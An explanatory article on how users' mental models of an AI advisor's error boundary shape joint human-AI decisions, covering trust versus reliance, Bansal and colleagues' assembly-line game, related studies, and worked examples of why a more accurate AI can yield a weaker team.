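# Mental models in human-AI teams: how users' expectations of an AI shape joint decisions

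## Deciding with an AI's advice: the basic ideas

A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what the system will do. When the system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that gives advice, the most useful thing to know is when the advice is likely to be wrong, because the person can then follow the AI where it is reliable and decide alone elsewhere. Researchers on human-AI teams study how people form mental models and how inaccurate ones affect joint decisions. They draw heavily on cognitive psychology and on older studies of pilots and plant operators who used automation.

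### One decision, step by step

A doctor is about to discharge a patient. Some patients return to hospital within 30 days, and the doctor can place a patient in a special outpatient program, which is costly. A classifier, meaning a machine-learning system that sorts cases into categories, processes the patient's record and recommends for or against the program. The doctor makes the final choice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use this example to introduce AI-advised decisions, and they describe the work as a cycle that repeats with every patient:

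1. A case arrives, the input xₜ.
2. The AI, which may be mistaken, recommends an action h(xₜ).
3. The person makes a decision uₜ. She either accepts the recommendation as final or overrides it, which means setting it aside and deciding herself.
4. An outcome follows, which the researchers express as a reward rₜ. It depends on the decision, on the action that would have been best (hidden at the time) and on other costs such as the doctor's time.

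The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all cycles. The person also learns from the fourth step, since each outcome is evidence about when the AI's recommendations are correct.

Suppose the classifier is wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who has noticed this examines those patients more carefully and accepts the classifier's recommendations for the rest. A colleague who has not noticed accepts the bad recommendation for those patients every time. The two doctors' patients therefore fare differently, even though the classifier is equally accurate for both.

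The scheme simplifies real work in at least two ways. Bansal and colleagues treat the choice as all or nothing, but a doctor may let a recommendation shift her judgment without settling it. Feedback in a hospital is also much poorer than the fourth step suggests. The doctor may wait a month for the outcome, and if a patient enters the program and stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the program worked or the patient never needed it.

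### What a mental model is

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide a decision before the event. His standard example, recounted in *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that gave the right tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. For Craik, a model had to give the same outputs as the real system for the same inputs, but did not need to resemble it.

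Philip Johnson-Laird developed a separate theory, set out in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, to explain how people understand what they hear and reason about it. On his account, a mental model shares, as far as possible, the structure of the situation it represents. People imagine the situations that a set of statements allows and conclude whatever is true in all of them. The theory also predicts that people will make some mistakes confidently. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that quick, intuitive models represent only what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false, so that nearly everyone falls for certain fallacies.

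A second book called *Mental Models*, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, came out in the same year. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Johnson-Laird's treatment as relatively general, while the chapters in Gentner and Stevens's collection deal with specific cases such as heat, electricity and falling objects. The opening chapter, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, is the closer precursor of research on AI advice because it is about people using devices. It distinguishes the conceptual model of a system, which designers and teachers invent and which should be accurate, consistent and complete, from the mental model users actually have. For Norman, the purpose of a mental model is to let a person understand and anticipate the system's behaviour. It has to work, but it does not have to be technically accurate and usually is not.

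Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they talked aloud. Although they were reasonably experienced, they mixed up the features of different machines and distrusted functions they knew about. They pressed the clear button several times, even on calculators that needed no clearing. He found this fairly sensible because it took almost no effort, worked on every calculator, and spared people from remembering which machine needed what. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people will accept extra physical effort in exchange for a simpler rule.

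Norman's 1988 book described how a user's mental model can come to differ from the designer's conceptual model. The designer never talks to the user directly, so the user has to work out the designer's model from the product, which Norman called the system image, as the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains. This is harder with a trained classifier. The maker of a calculator could state exactly what the clear button did. The developers of a classifier can report its average accuracy, but they usually cannot list in advance the patients it will get wrong. They therefore have no complete conceptual model of its errors to give the doctor, who has to learn about them from experience.

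Bansal and colleagues define this part of the mental model as a function m: x′ → {T, F}, whose output is whether the person trusts the AI to get a given case right. Here x′ stands for the features of the case that the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may draw on recent test results and trends. The AI's error boundary is the true division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A richer version of m would also take in the AI's answer and stated confidence, and would return a probability.

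### Functional, structural and shared models

*Tell Me More* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a functional mental model, which is knowledge of how to use a system, from a structural one, which is knowledge of how it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". This functional model is crude, but it correctly predicts that she will lose her work if she switches off the computer without saving. She would need structural knowledge to mend a computer that fails to start.

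Neither definition mentions when a system fails, which is central to using AI advice. A doctor with a good functional model of the classifier knows what its recommendation means. For that mental model to be of much use, the doctor also needs to know for which patients the recommendation tends to be wrong. A doctor with a structural model knows something about the training data and how the classifier weighs a patient's features, but this knowledge may not give the doctor a good functional model.

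The evidence is mixed, but in the 2012 study structural teaching helped people to control a personalised internet radio station. The 62 participants used the station for five days. Half of them had a 15-minute tutorial on its functions, and the other half had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the system chose songs. The second group scored higher on questions about how to steer the station towards a stated goal, both on the first day and on the last, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. The participants whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get the station working to their satisfaction.

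Understanding how an AI works may not help people catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Beforehand, some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched a version that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar errors in some of the assistant's suggestions. Participants who had seen the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a sense of understanding may have led to too much trust. This result should be treated with some caution, because the errors were staged and an eight-person pilot had found the opposite. In the pilot,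 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group without the explanation contained grammatical errors, compared with 11% in the group with it. Still, the study gives a reason to distinguish knowing how an AI works from knowing when it errs.

Research on human teams uses a related term, the shared mental model, and usually cites Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, for it. Members of a surgical or military team have to anticipate one another's needs and actions, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) argue that they must think somewhat alike to do so. This similarity can concern the task or the team. Mathieu, Goodwin and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, measured agreement about each separately in 56 pairs of students who flew simulated combat missions.

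Partners' pictures of a situation can drift apart simply because nobody passes on new information. In *Are you with me*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied 20 pairs in which one person had written descriptions of the targets and the other had binoculars. They counted 1,447 mismatches between the partners' pictures. The largest group was omissions, where one partner's picture lacked something the other knew.

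Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that a person's picture of a teammate's skills and knowledge is one component of a shared mental model. This component applies to AI advice more directly than the others do. In the hospital example, the doctor has to do all the adjusting, because the classifier has no representation of her and so cannot detect that she has misunderstood it or warn her about a gap in what she knows.

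### Trust and reliance

A mental model consists largely of beliefs, which affect decisions indirectly. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe a sequence, adopted by much later work, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour, how far the person's decisions follow the system. Some researchers instead define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk.

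People often rely more on systems they trust more, but trust and reliance can differ. A doctor may distrust the readmission classifier because she has seen it misjudge several of her patients. On a quiet day she reads the full record and decides for herself. On a day with twenty discharges before evening, she accepts one recommendation after another because she has no time to read the records she would need to override them. A questionnaire would show low trust, while the hospital's log would show almost complete reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Time pressure reduced reliance there because switching the automation on took effort, but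 it increases the doctor's reliance because accepting a recommendation already on the screen takes less effort than reading the record.

Studies that report only how much people say they trust an AI do not show whether anyone's decisions improved. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Four outcomes

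The AI can be right or wrong about a case, and the person can accept or override. That gives four outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | Good advice, followed | Over-reliance: the AI's error becomes the team's error |
| **The person overrides** | Under-reliance: good advice, rejected | The person has caught the error and must now find the right answer |

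Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. When there are several options, a person who catches the AI's error may still choose another wrong answer. The harm from under-reliance also varies. If the doctor sets aside a correct recommendation, works through the record and reaches the same conclusion, she has lost only time. If she reaches the opposite conclusion, the wrong patient gets the place in the program or the right one misses it.

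The rate at which someone accepts advice is weak evidence of which of these outcomes they are getting. Suppose the classifier is right about 80 patients in 100. One doctor accepts exactly those 80 recommendations and overrides the other 20. Another also accepts 80, but she has no idea where the classifier errs, so her choices are unrelated to its mistakes. On average, she accepts 64 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and overrides 16 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. Acceptance can also be a coincidence, when the doctor would have made the same choice without advice. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

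A team achieves complementarity when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the doctor by herself would be right about 75 patients in 100 and the classifier about 80, a team that gets 85 right achieves complementarity. Getting 78 right would improve on the doctor's own result but still fall short of the classifier's.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often that confidence is right. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to a large batch of recommendations is well calibrated at that level if about 90% of them are correct. Lee and See also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. A classifier's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated in the first sense while a doctor trusts the classifier far too much.

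### From autopilots to language models

These questions are older than machine-learning advice. Lee and See begin with accidents such as that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Automation researchers called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse, and they mostly saw the operator's choice as whether to engage a system or switch it off. They already considered an accurate mental model part of the solution. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace to the 1980s the idea that trust in automation starts with a mental model good enough to predict the system's behaviour.

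Machine-learning classifiers made the choice smaller and much more frequent. A doctor, a loan officer or a recruiter receives one recommendation per case and decides whether to accept it. Since the task stays the same, the person can in principle learn where the AI goes wrong by seeing many similar cases, and researchers can count how often people accept or reject correct and incorrect recommendations.

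Most of this structure applies only loosely to general-purpose language models. A writing assistant has no fixed list of cases, and a user can edit a suggestion as well as accept or reject it. Its failures can also be subtle, as Rismani and colleagues point out, and rarely cause severe harm immediately, so users may get little of the feedback that the fourth step of the cycle supplies. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) studies what people expect of AI search tools that answer in conversation.

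The larger change is that someone using a language model also chooses, before seeing any advice, which tasks to give it, such as a letter, a tax question or a piece of code. The doctor only has to judge the classifier's recommendations, because the hospital has already decided that it will assess readmission risk. The language model user's choice depends on how well they expect the AI to do a kind of task that they may never have seen it do.

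## The error boundary and how well people learn it

How well a doctor can learn where her classifier goes wrong depends on the pattern of its mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each correct for 80 out of 100 patients. One fails on a group of patients she can recognise, while the other fails on patients with nothing visibly in common. The first will be much more useful to her.

### The boundary and the user's version of it

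Bansal and colleagues write the error boundary as a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, which returns true if the AI's recommendation h(x) is correct for case x. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates the patients the classifier would send to the outpatient program from those it would not. The classifier can recommend the program with high confidence for a patient far from the decision boundary and still be wrong.

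The doctor's mental model m is her estimate of f, based only on x′, the features she can see. Suppose the classifier misjudges patients whose kidney readings have risen for three days in a row, but her screen shows only today's reading. Two patients with the same reading look identical to her even when the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, and no mental model built from that screen can separate them. The best she can do is learn how often the classifier is right about patients who look like this, P(f = T | x′), and decide whether that is often enough.

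### What makes a boundary hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of the error boundary and one of the task.

An error boundary is parsimonious if it has a short description. Suppose the classifier is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and about younger patients with low blood pressure:

(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

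Each condition, such as "age = old", is a literal, and each bracket of literals joined by "and" is a conjunction. This boundary therefore has two conjunctions of two literals each. If the classifier were wrong only about young patients with low blood pressure, the boundary would need only one conjunction and would be more parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues chose this form because it let them vary complexity in countable steps, but a real classifier's errors need not fit any such formula.

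Stochasticity is the amount of chance that remains in the errors once the description is known. If the classifier always errs for young patients with low blood pressure and never errs for anyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets 10% of those young patients right, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who knows the rule perfectly will still sometimes be surprised. One cause is a mismatch between the information available to the AI and to the person, as with the kidney readings. Another is that developers often prefer a simpler model that gets some cases near its decision boundary wrong, which can make its errors irregular. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable, since some patients return to hospital for reasons that no record contains.

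Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. With more features, people have more possible rules to consider when looking for the pattern in the AI's errors. If objects differ in colour, size and shape, with two possible values for each, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and circle". With five such features there are 40, and with ten there are 180. If the error boundary may consist of two such rules, there are as many as 66 possible pairs with three features and about 16,000 with ten. Extra features may make the AI more accurate, so developers have a reason to add them even though they make its errors harder to learn.

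### Marvin and the assembly line

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues used CAJA, a game platform that imitates AI-advised decisions. Objects move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI named Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or click a "compute" button that supplies the right one. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, and players were not supposed to learn it. To score well, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

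Accepting earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong. Computing earned nothing in either case. If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting is worth

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.8. More generally, with a gain g for a correct acceptance and a loss l for a wrong one, accepting beats computing only when p exceeds l/(g + l). Equal stakes would put the threshold at 50%. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty steep to imitate high-stakes work, and the effect is that blind trust loses money even with a fairly good AI. A player who accepted everything from a Marvin that was right 75% of the time would lose a cent per object.

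The researchers then varied how noisy Marvin's errors were. They described each condition by two numbers: the chance of an error on objects that do not fit the error rule, and the chance on objects that do. In the condition (0, 1), for example, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The payoffs give the average value of accepting in each case.

| Condition | Accepting an object that does not fit the rule | Accepting an object that fits the rule |
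|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| (0, 0.7) | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In all four conditions, a player who knows the rule should compute when the object fits it and accept when it does not. But knowing the rule helps much less in the last condition, where Marvin is right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, only five points above the break-even level. If that accuracy fell below 80%, the best policy would be to ignore Marvin altogether.

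The rule is also harder to find in the (0.15, 0.85) condition. When Marvin errs only on objects that fit the rule, every loss is a reliable clue to it. But if one object in four fits the rule, about a third of Marvin's errors in the (0.15, 0.85) condition would come from objects that do not fit it, and these would mislead a player who tried to learn from them.

### What the players learned

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They discarded the lowest-performing quarter of workers to remove spam. They measured learning by simple regret, the gap between what a worker earned and what someone who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned. Regret was highest at the start and in rounds where Marvin was wrong, and it fell as workers played more rounds.

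Learning could be uneven, as one worker's record shows. She could see three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about small circles. She soon began to override Marvin on small red circles, apparently because accepting an earlier recommendation had cost her money. She kept making wrong decisions about small blue circles until she learned to override those too. She began to treat all small circles alike only after another mistake on a small red one. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

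Her early mental model was over-fitted, since it covered only some of the objects that Marvin got wrong. An over-generalised model covers too many, and might include every small object when only small circles are a problem. If the eight possible kinds of object are equally common, over-fitting is the more expensive mistake. Someone who suspects only small red circles will accept Marvin's advice on small blue circles and lose 16 cents each time. Someone who suspects everything small will compute needlessly for two kinds of small square and forgo 4 cents each time. Over one object of each kind, the over-fitted model costs 16 cents and the over-generalised one 8. Where a missed error is expensive, it is better to suspect too much than too little while still learning.

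Simpler boundaries led to better scores. Workers earned more when the error rule had one conjunction, such as "red and square", than when it had two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". The researchers gave different workers different rules of the same form because some features are easier to notice than others. Scores generally fell when more features were visible.

Adding literals to a single conjunction, however, improved workers' performance for a given number of features, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious by the formal count. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific, because "small and circle" fits fewer kinds of object than "small" alone. A second conjunction widens the range of objects that Marvin gets wrong, so unless Marvin's overall error rate stayed the same, the lower scores with two conjunctions may reflect more frequent errors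 as well as a harder rule.

Noise made the largest difference. In the three conditions with errors on one side only, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time to 100%. When errors fell on both sides, the share stayed close to 50%, about chance level. Workers also found it harder to trust Marvin as the one-sided errors became noisier. In the (0, 0.7) condition, Marvin was right in more rounds, yet fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of this distrust may have been sensible, because accepting when an object fits the rule loses 10 cents on average, even though Marvin is right three times in ten.

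The learning curves probably overstate somewhat how well people learn the boundary, because the researchers excluded workers based on their performance. This removes spammers, but it can also remove honest workers who never find the rule. The result for two-sided errors is therefore more striking, since even the better workers did little better than chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should consider these properties of the boundary alongside accuracy when they choose a model, and perhaps build them into its training. They also warn that the properties can conflict, because making a boundary more parsimonious might make it more stochastic.

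### Less tidy tasks

The game is designed to exclude expertise. A doctor may see that a recommendation makes no sense for her patient even if she doesn't know when the classifier tends to fail. Marvin's users had no comparable expertise. In other respects their task was easier than a doctor's. The compute button was always right, whereas a doctor who overrides a recommendation may be wrong herself. Users also learned the result immediately, while a doctor may wait a month. Finally, the pattern in Marvin's errors involved features from a short list that users could see.

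A study in a more complex setting suggests that the short list may have mattered a great deal. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes work for an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Participants had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. On a custom map, two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of attackers, and the player could control both groups or hand one to an AI. The researchers planted failures that made the AI perform poorly in about a third of the waves. One rule made it fail if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. The AI would then move its marines towards the enemy without attacking.

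Formally, this rule is as simple as "small and circle", since each is a conjunction of two literals. Yet Druce and colleagues found no evidence that players' mental models or performance improved significantly until they received explanations of the AI's actions. The difference may arise because size and shape were among the few things the assembly-line game displayed, while a StarCraft player has little reason to check whether the number of marines is odd. Bansal and colleagues define parsimony by the number of conditions in a rule, not by how likely a person is to think of them.

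Prior experience also got in the way. Some participants were used to commercial game AI, which performs well or as expected in most situations, and after a few bad failures they called this one terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood the explanations but rejected them because no human would fail in that way. Once participants understood the rules, they made better choices about when to use the AI. They also used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant, which prevented the failure. The accept-or-override scheme does not cover this strategy, because in that scheme the person only responds to each case as it arises. Druce and colleagues do not report the number of participants or the effect sizes in this paper. An experimenter accompanied the explanations with a tutorial, so the study shows that people can use such knowledge when they get a lot of help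 acquiring it.

Planted failures also have neater boundaries than natural ones. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. Its score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies, moved the player or marked some patches of the board as already visited, none of which should have made the game harder. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. An observer could say little about its error boundary except that it fails in situations that look unfamiliar to it, and people have no way of knowing which situations those are.

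*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) measured naturally occurring errors in a word game. People guessed a secret word from one-word hints given by an AI, WordBot. For the word "Paris", its hints were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers judged 35% of WordBot's hints about places to be bad, compared with 11% of its hints about food. WordBot was weaker on geography than on food, but this error boundary is far noisier than any in Marvin's game. Even the condition that was too hard for Marvin's users had error rates of 85% and 15% on the two sides of the boundary.

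After watching 11 people play while thinking aloud, Gero and colleagues ran the game online with 89 others, who played either five or ten rounds and then answered questions about WordBot. The answers did not differ significantly between those who played five rounds and those who played ten. Players who won at least as often as the median had a more accurate picture in some respects: they were less likely to believe that WordBot remembered earlier rounds or adjusted its hints to wrong guesses, and it did not do much of either. The more and less successful players did not differ significantly in their beliefs about what WordBot knew about places, food or popular culture, which is the part closest to an error boundary. Gero and colleagues suggest that players may have seen too little of this knowledge, and five or ten words would indeed reveal little about a difference between 35% and 11%. The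 comparison also does not show whether a better mental model helped people win, because players who lost more often may have formed a worse one after the hints confused them.

If users learn slowly from experience, one could tell them in advance how the AI fails. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested this with 80 online participants, who had to place food and a generator on maps of a storm-struck city. Two AI agents each suggested a location and supplied a map that combined flooding with no-go areas. Each agent was right half of the time. The agents' maps were identical for half of the participants and conflicted for the rest, in which case one map was wrong. Half of each group received an explanation of the agents' errors and how they affected the maps.

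When the agents agreed with each other, the explanation made almost no difference to placement quality. When the agents conflicted, participants without the explanation did better on average, spending longer on each decision and looking at more of the information. Participants with the explanation worked faster and agreed with the agents more often, but their reliance was no more appropriate. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation at first created an illusion of understanding, much as Rismani and colleagues suspected their writing-assistant video did. They also suggest that the apparent conflict between the maps made participants without the explanation more vigilant.

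They also argue that the explanation helped more over time, because only the group that received it improved significantly over the 12 tasks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the informed group gained about 1.0 point per task and the uninformed group about 0.6, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, so the two groups may have learned at the same rate. The explanation was also about why the agents erred, and participants still had to work out which map was wrong in each task.

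Few studies have varied the pattern of an AI's errors as Bansal and colleagues did. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still describes such comparisons as rare. Existing studies are also hard to compare because they use different methods to study mental models. Bansal and colleagues inferred them from choices, Gero and colleagues used a survey, and Narayanan and Feigh tried to instil them through instructions. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies that elicited people's mental models, calls the use of the concept fragmented and the methods diverse.

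### Open-ended input and output

The definition of f still applies to a language model, but each of its parts is harder to specify. The input x can be any text, so there is no fixed list of features in which to look for a pattern. The output h(x) may be partly right, or right for one purpose and useless for another. The language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, in which case even a perfect mental model based on the prompt alone could not predict with certainty whether the answer will be right.

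Features that a person would consider irrelevant can also affect an AI's performance. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, cites evidence that AI models are sensitive to superficial rewording, distracting material and formatting. Standard theories of human testing treat a person's deviations from their underlying ability as random noise. For AI, the paper proposes modelling performance as ability plus several systematic shifts and random error. These shifts look like noise to a user who does not suspect that wording matters. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, an error boundary can therefore be stochastic to the user even when it is systematic and the user can see the whole input.

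Translation is a useful intermediate case because the output is free text but the task stays the same. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) found a way to define errors in such output. Their 45 participants listened to short French passages and saw a machine translation of each sentence, along with a multiple-choice question in English. Participants chose which sentences to send to a "professional" for re-translation, and then a separate AI answered the question from the English text. The researchers had picked questions that this AI answered correctly when given a perfect translation, so a translation counted as wrong if it led to a wrong answer, regardless of its style.

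A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction proportional to the share of sentences re-translated, and a wrong answer lost 6. Suppose a passage has four sentences and only one looks doubtful. Having that sentence re-translated earns 9 points if it was the only problem. Accepting the translation as it is earns 18p − 6 points on average, where p is the chance that it is good enough. Accepting is better only if p is above about 83%, so participants needed slightly more confidence in the machine than Marvin's users did.

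Of the 16 passages, 11 contained errors that led to a wrong answer, so someone who accepted every translation would have got five questions right, or 31%. Participants averaged 68%, so they repaired a little over half of the faulty passages. Their scores improved over time, but this depended on how much French they knew. Participants with intermediate French improved fastest, and fluent ones did well from early on. Those with basic French got worse, as measured by regret, because they sent off more and more sentences to avoid the penalty.

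Han and colleagues also gave some participants extra help. A transcript of the French speech raised the average score from 46.9 to 49.8, and most of the benefit went to intermediate speakers. Fluent speakers did worse with it, perhaps because they listened less carefully. Highlighting likely errors produced the most correct answers, 70%, but the lowest average score, 38.5, because participants tended to send off whatever the system highlighted. Each combination of French level and type of help had only four to seven people, so the differences between them are uncertain. The highlights also came from comparing the translation with a correct English version, which someone who needs a translation would not have.

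The participants' progress depended on the kind of error. They became better at catching incomplete or unnatural translations and errors caused by unclear or similar-sounding speech. They dealt fairly well with rare words and names from the start. They did worst on errors related to the topic, although the topic would have given them the shortest rule, since most of the faulty passages were about sport and most of the sound ones were about science. Participants knew that every passage would be about one of these two subjects, but the screen did not label the topic, and few seem to have used it as a clue.

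## Why a more accurate AI can make a weaker team

Developers usually compare AI systems by their accuracy. When a person makes the final decision, however, the more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. The argument has three premises:

1. The team's result depends on which recommendations the person accepts and which she overrides.
2. That choice depends on her mental model of when the AI is right.
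3. The AI's average accuracy does not determine how easily she can learn where it errs.

If all three hold, an AI can be more accurate than its rival but make errors so hard to anticipate that the team does worse with it. The argument shows only that this can happen, but whether it does in a given case depends on how the gain in accuracy compares with the harm from those errors.

### Two AIs and 1,000 patients

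Suppose a doctor has to assess 1,000 patients. On her own, she would be right 85% of the time, whichever patients she looked at. She can use one of two classifiers.

AI A is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, and she can see no pattern in its 100 errors. In any group of patients she picks out, A will be correct for roughly 90% of them, and she would be correct for 85%. Her best policy is to accept all of A's answers, which makes the team right 90.0% of the time.

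AI B is right about only 860 patients, but all 140 of its errors fall within a group of 160 patients whom she can recognise. She overrides B for that group and gets 136 of the 160 right. B is right about the other 840, so the team gets 976 patients right, or 97.6%, even though B is four points less accurate than A.

This result assumes that she knows B's error boundary perfectly. The table shows what happens when she does not.

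| AI and policy | Right among accepted | Right among overridden | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 900 of 1,000 | – | 90.0% |
| B, overrides the whole group of 160 | 840 of 840 | 136 of 160 | 97.6% |
| B, overrides 400 patients, including the whole group | 600 of 600 | 340 of 400 | 94.0% |
| B, recognises half of the group (80 patients, 70 errors) | 850 of 920 | 68 of 80 | 91.8% |
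| B, accepts everything | 860 of 1,000 | – | 86.0% |

One formula gives every row. Let q be the AI's overall accuracy and s the share of cases the doctor overrides. On those cases the AI would have been right at rate p, and she is right at rate a. Then

team accuracy = q + s(a − p).

For B and the whole group, the team's accuracy is 0.86 + 0.16 × (0.85 − 0.125) = 0.976. The second term is the gain from her mental model, which is large when she can identify many cases where the AI is much less accurate than she is. With A she can identify no such cases, so each override slightly lowers the team's accuracy on average.

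The doctor can do better with B than with A even if she doesn't know exactly where B errs. If B's errors are spread evenly through the group, she needs to recognise only about 35% of the group. If she is too cautious, she can override B for as many as 666 patients, including the whole group, and still do better than with A. But a doctor who knows nothing about B's errors and accepts all its recommendations does four points worse than she would with A. Because B is better only for someone who has learned something about it, A might be the better choice for a doctor who will use the system for just a week.

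The example also assumes that she is as good with B's difficult patients as with any others. Patients who are hard for a classifier may also be hard for doctors. B keeps its advantage if she gets more than 60 of the 160 right, but in practice the overlap between an AI's errors and people's can be considerable. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) compared several tasks and found that the AI's errors correlated with people's much more strongly in judging Amazon book reviews than in the other tasks. AI assistance also improved performance less on that task.

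The assembly-line game provides some evidence for the second premise. In one version, Marvin was right 80% of the time, just often enough for players to break even on average if they accepted all its recommendations. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) describes how the researchers asked players when they thought Marvin was wrong and graded the answers without looking at the players' scores. Players who described the error rule correctly scored highest, followed by those who described part of it, then those who were unsure or wrong. More attentive players may also have done better for other reasons, but the game offered few other ways to score well.

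### The cost of overriding

In the example, the doctor can override the AI as often as she likes without penalty. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, account for the effort of deciding alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses β, which is at least 1. Overriding loses a further λ, whether or not the person's own answer is right.

If the AI's recommendation has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth

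p − β(1 − p) = (1 + β)p − β

on average. If the person would be right with probability a, overriding is worth

a − β(1 − a) − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ.

She should accept when the first quantity is at least as large as the second. The β terms cancel, and dividing by 1 + β gives

p ≥ c, where c = a − λ/(1 + β).

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold c is 0.75. Even a person who never makes mistakes should accept a recommendation that has at least a 75% chance of being right, because doing the work herself would take away half of what a correct decision earns. The same rule gives the 80% break-even point in Marvin's game, where a = 1 and λ/(1 + β) = 0.2. A less accurate person should accept more readily. If a falls to 0.8, for example, c falls to 0.55. A larger penalty for mistakes calls for more caution, and if β rises to 5, c rises to about 0.92.

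Bansal and colleagues assume that the person takes the AI's stated confidence as p. Her mental model is then a single cut-off, c. She accepts recommendations with confidence of at least c and ignores the rest, so it makes no difference whether the rest are right. A developer could give up accuracy below the cut-off to get more correct recommendations above it, and the team would benefit even if the AI's overall accuracy fell.

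Effort also changes the ranking in the two-AI example. With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a doctor who is right 85% of the time, each override is worth 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Accepting everything from A is worth 0.80 per patient. B is still better if she knows the whole group (0.872), but not if she recognises only half of it (0.796). Overriding 400 recommendations gets 94% of decisions right, but it is now the worst policy at 0.68, below even accepting everything from B (0.72). How good her mental model must be for B to be the better choice therefore depends on how much her time is worth.

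### Training an AI for the team

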